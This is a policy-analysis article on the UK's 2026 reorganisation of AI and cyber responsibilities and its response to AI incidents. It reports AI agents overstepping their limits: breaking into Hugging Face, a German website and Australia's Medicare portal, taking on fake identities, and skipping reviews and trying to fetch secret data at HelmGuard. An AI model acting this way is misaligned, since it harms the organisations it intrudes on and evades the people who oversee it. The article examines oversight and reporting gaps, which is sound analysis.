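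Both men knew DSIT well, but both had done their best-known government work under the prime minister who created it. Hogarth's warning is more useful because people can check it against the number of specialists who leave.

The industry's main worry was delay. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had said Britain had two years to secure a place in AI. Raconteur reported industry estimates that the reorganisation could take up six months of that. If both figures are right, it took up a quarter of the available time, but both are little more than informed guesses.

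Many of the same people welcomed the Cabinet seat for an AI minister. Matt Harris of Hewlett Packard Enterprise liked the appointment but did not want DSIT's work to stall. Andy Sellars of Cornerstone, which makes chips that use light, thought Narayan's record on semiconductors could help that industry.

Some university leaders changed their minds within days. Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of Birmingham, had not wanted universities to be "a small cog" in a large business department, but soon said he was enthusiastic, according to Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026). The magazine found it unsurprising that universities had accepted the department that now funds them. It also thought there was a good case that a bigger department would have a stronger voice in Cabinet, and that ministers' ability and influence mattered more than the department's name.

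The case for the Cabinet seat is weaker than it sounds, because AI was already represented in Cabinet. As technology secretary, Kendall was a full member and ran the department responsible for AI. Burnham replaced her with a minister who attends Cabinet and deals mainly with AI but runs no department, so the subject gets more attention but its minister has less administrative power. Burnham could also have let an AI minister attend Cabinet without abolishing a department.

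Burnham has since become an advocate of the post. LBC reported that on 30 November he told the Liaison Committee he was "extremely relieved" that he had created it, and credited Narayan with greatly improving everyone's understanding of AI. Prime ministers usually praise their own appointments, but Burnham also said he had needed persuading to make this one, which few of them admit.

### AI security and cyber policy in different departments

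DSIT had been in charge of both AI and cyber policy since 2023. In July 2026, AI security went to the Cabinet Office and cyber policy to DCMS, and The Record noted that this was the first time the two had been in separate departments.

Suppose the AI Security Institute finds that a new model can break into a records system that many hospitals use. The institute would report this within the Cabinet Office, but DCMS is responsible for the law on how hospitals protect their computers, and the National Cyber Security Centre would warn the hospitals. Before July, the officials who test models and those who work on the law had the same secretary of state. The cyber security centre was always outside DSIT, so even then someone had to pass the warning outside the department.

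Burnham limited the disruption by keeping the cyber minister, Liz Lloyd, who had held the brief since September 2025. She was taking the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through the Lords, and a new minister would have had about six weeks to learn it. Lloyd has posts in DCMS and BIST, and Narayan has posts in the Cabinet Office and BIST. BIST, the department they share, is responsible for neither AI security nor cyber policy.

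DCMS also has to deal with online safety and the renewal of the BBC's charter, both politically sensitive. Whitehall sources told The Record that the department's permanent secretary knew cyber security well, but that her staff would still need support from ministers.

Having telecoms and cyber security in one department had not guaranteed strong protection either. While DSIT was responsible for both, the government moved to weaken proposed safeguards for phone networks after the companies lobbied against them. It had drawn up the safeguards in response to the Salt Typhoon espionage campaign.

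### The response to the summer's break-ins

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the same month that Britain changed prime minister and lost its technology department. More cases came out in early September. According to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks. Britain could not have responded quickly to an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, however its departments were arranged.

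The AI Security Institute was already studying this kind of behaviour, and by 4 September it had reported on an Anthropic model that took on several fake identities. Ministers were slower. On 7 September, at least five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Narayan told the Commons that AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. Much of the gap is because MPs are usually away in August, but ministers can make announcements at any time of year.

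Kelly (2026) reported that day in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were also asking for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

Two Commons committees wrote to Narayan that month. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked about the reporting rules. She also asked how the attack affected the UK's approach to AI safety, how confident ministers were in the companies' testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons).

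The rest of her letter concerned Clifford. Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had put in place. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. No reply appears to have been published by early December.

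Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote on 16 September about AI regulation. Narayan replied within a week, welcoming the committee's plan for a hearing on trust and AI security and agreeing to meet Byrne in October, but made no commitment on the law.

Onwurah acted quickly by international standards. A US Senate subcommittee began its own inquiry into the Hugging Face attack on 9 September, five days after her letter, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, sent 16 detailed questions directly to OpenAI and demanded documents, whereas Onwurah sent hers to a minister, who would have to get much of the information from the same American company.

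### The measures of 12 October

The government's fullest response came on 12 October, about three months after the attack. Narayan announced that he, Lloyd and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, would jointly lead the urgent use of advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses in government systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Narayan and Lloyd alone hold posts in three departments between them.

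The work itself was further along than most of what Narayan announced. The two pilot schemes he wanted to extend had covered 548 collections of computer code, and a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. At least some of this work probably began under DSIT, so not all of it can be credited to the new structure.

Preparations for an incident involving AI agents were at an earlier stage. At the start of his written statement, Narayan said he would "establish a specialist capability" to respond to major incidents. He later described this as "developing our plans", with the cyber security centre, DCMS and the AI Security Institute taking part. He did not name a minister or department to run the response.

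Besides possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Narayan mentioned verification, or checking whether a company's claims about how it built and tested a system are true. Narayan said the government would "explore" how British expertise in computer hardware could help.

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected partly to the wording of the plans. ITPro reported Nuala Polo's point that, under ministers' plans, protections would be "considered", the bill "explored" and near-miss reporting "looked at". The text supports her point. The Cabinet Office promised to work through the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures, but set no date for finishing.

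Some people in the industry had practical doubts. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined an incident. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, it took months for anyone to detect and disclose the intrusion. A 24-hour reporting deadline does little good if an organisation takes months to notice an incident.

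### From promise to clause

The government answered part of Polo's criticism a week later. On 19 October it tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. An industry consultation and secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under an Act, would follow.

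Commentators disagreed about whether the new clause went too far or not far enough. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it gave ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. The developer of a model used by an energy company, for example, might count as a critical supplier. Smith feared that developers would release models later in Britain, and cited research which found that they had already delayed or withheld 7% of releases there, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

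Miller, in *Cyber security*, thought the bill addressed only a small part of the problem. The clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but Miller argued that many businesses never had oversight in the first place. At his own company, HelmGuard, AI agents had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and, in one case, tried to fetch secret data from live systems. The company's defences stopped that attempt, so no incident occurred and the company would have no duty to report the attempt. Miller's firm may gain from stricter rules, but the gap he identified is real. Narayan had spoken on 12 October of finding ways to identify and report near misses, but reporting them would still be voluntary under the bill.

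Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments in the Lords, which left little time to examine it. MPs could question it in a debate in late November, but when Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. He may just have been badly prepared. But critics of the split predicted this kind of difficulty, since the people who know most about what AI agents do work in the Cabinet Office and the bill belongs to DCMS.

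Ministers rejected a "kill switch" proposed by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reported their argument that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model here would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere. That is true, but a power to stop one agent from running in British hospitals could still protect their patients. The article's own, better objection is that a large organisation may run thousands of connected models and services, so it needs to know which passwords and networks an agent can reach and be able to cut off that agent alone. The government's plan for agent incidents could make departments practise this.

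By the first days of December the main promises stood as follows.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI incidents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Clause added in the Lords and debated by MPs; bill not yet law |
| Reporting of near misses | Voluntary, according to Miller |
| Plan for incidents involving AI agents | In development, with no announced completion date |
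| Cyber defence and testing of advanced AI | £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last spending review |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December; first promised for the summer |
| Support for verification | Details due "in the coming months" |

The £500 million was the firmest commitment, but it also has to pay for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it will go on testing AI models. Even so, the direct cost of setting up a department is small by comparison. The delay to the action plan was a more obvious harm from the summer's upheaval, though Starmer's resignation caused it before Burnham had abolished anything.

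### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The new arrangement was tested on Thursday 26 November, when attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Officials took online services down as a precaution but kept paying pensions and benefits. Burnham told MPs the following Monday that there was no evidence the attackers had taken personal data. He ordered his check of every department's defences within four days of the attack. A comparable response to the summer's incidents had taken months, but those incidents happened in other organisations' computers, which were not needed to pay pensions.

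Ministers were less consistent about the cause. Burnham first told the committee that the speed of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, then said "we are confirming" it, while Downing Street said only that the evidence suggested it. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, pointed out that Burnham had not explained whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack. The difference matters in deciding who should be responsible. Hacking by people with better tools is a familiar crime that the police and the cyber security centre know how to handle, but an attack by an AI agent might need the AI Security Institute.

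The attack also showed that the bill's new rules did not clearly cover government services. 10 Downing Street said ministers would table another amendment, committing them to review whether the rules should cover those services. The wording was similar to that of the October announcements, which had drawn criticism.

Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But the centre stressed that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. Much of the defence against these attacks is therefore ordinary maintenance, such as replacing old systems and installing updates, and each department has to do this itself, whichever one is responsible for AI policy.

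### Signs to look for by the end of 2027

The reorganisation did not halt work on AI. In a little over four months, ministers from different departments announced joint work, tabled a clause and found money. But that is far too short a time to show that the new structure is better than DSIT would have been. Narayan, Lloyd and the AI Security Institute had all been doing much the same work in DSIT, and the bill was already before Parliament. A technology secretary might have done the same things after a summer in which AI agents kept breaking into other organisations.

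Some administrative details were still unfinished. When the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to Burnham on its website on 30 November, the page's footer still described the institute as part of DSIT. The error was minor, but a member of the public trying to report a danger could reasonably have written to a department that no longer existed.

Better evidence should be available by the end of 2027.

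| What to check | For the new structure | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for AI agent incidents | It names who is in charge, and departments have rehearsed it | Ministers are still developing it |
| Rules under the AI clause | They are in force, and officials have used them to investigate an incident | The consultation has stalled between the Cabinet Office and DCMS |
| AI Security Institute | It has kept its specialists and tests the leading models before release | Specialists have left because of the move, or companies have withdrawn access |
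| Cabinet committee on AI | It meets regularly and has settled disputes between departments | It has stopped meeting while ministers deal with another crisis |
| Responsibility for AI | It has stayed where it was | Another reorganisation has moved it |

The committee may be the most telling of these, because the ministerial subcommittee on hazards stopped meeting in 2017, soon after ministers called pandemic influenza the greatest risk facing the country. Burnham's committee could lapse just as quickly if it depends on his interest. If it is still doing useful work when AI has dropped out of the news, the change will have achieved something that DSIT's critics thought it could not.

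The Manchester Compact, the international agreement Burnham hopes for, is a poorer guide. Britain is due to host the G20 leaders in November 2027, and he has acknowledged that the world needs to move faster than that, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Other governments could refuse to sign, or could sign a vague text, regardless of how well Britain organises its departments. A year without a serious AI incident in Britain would also prove little, since the country might just have been lucky.
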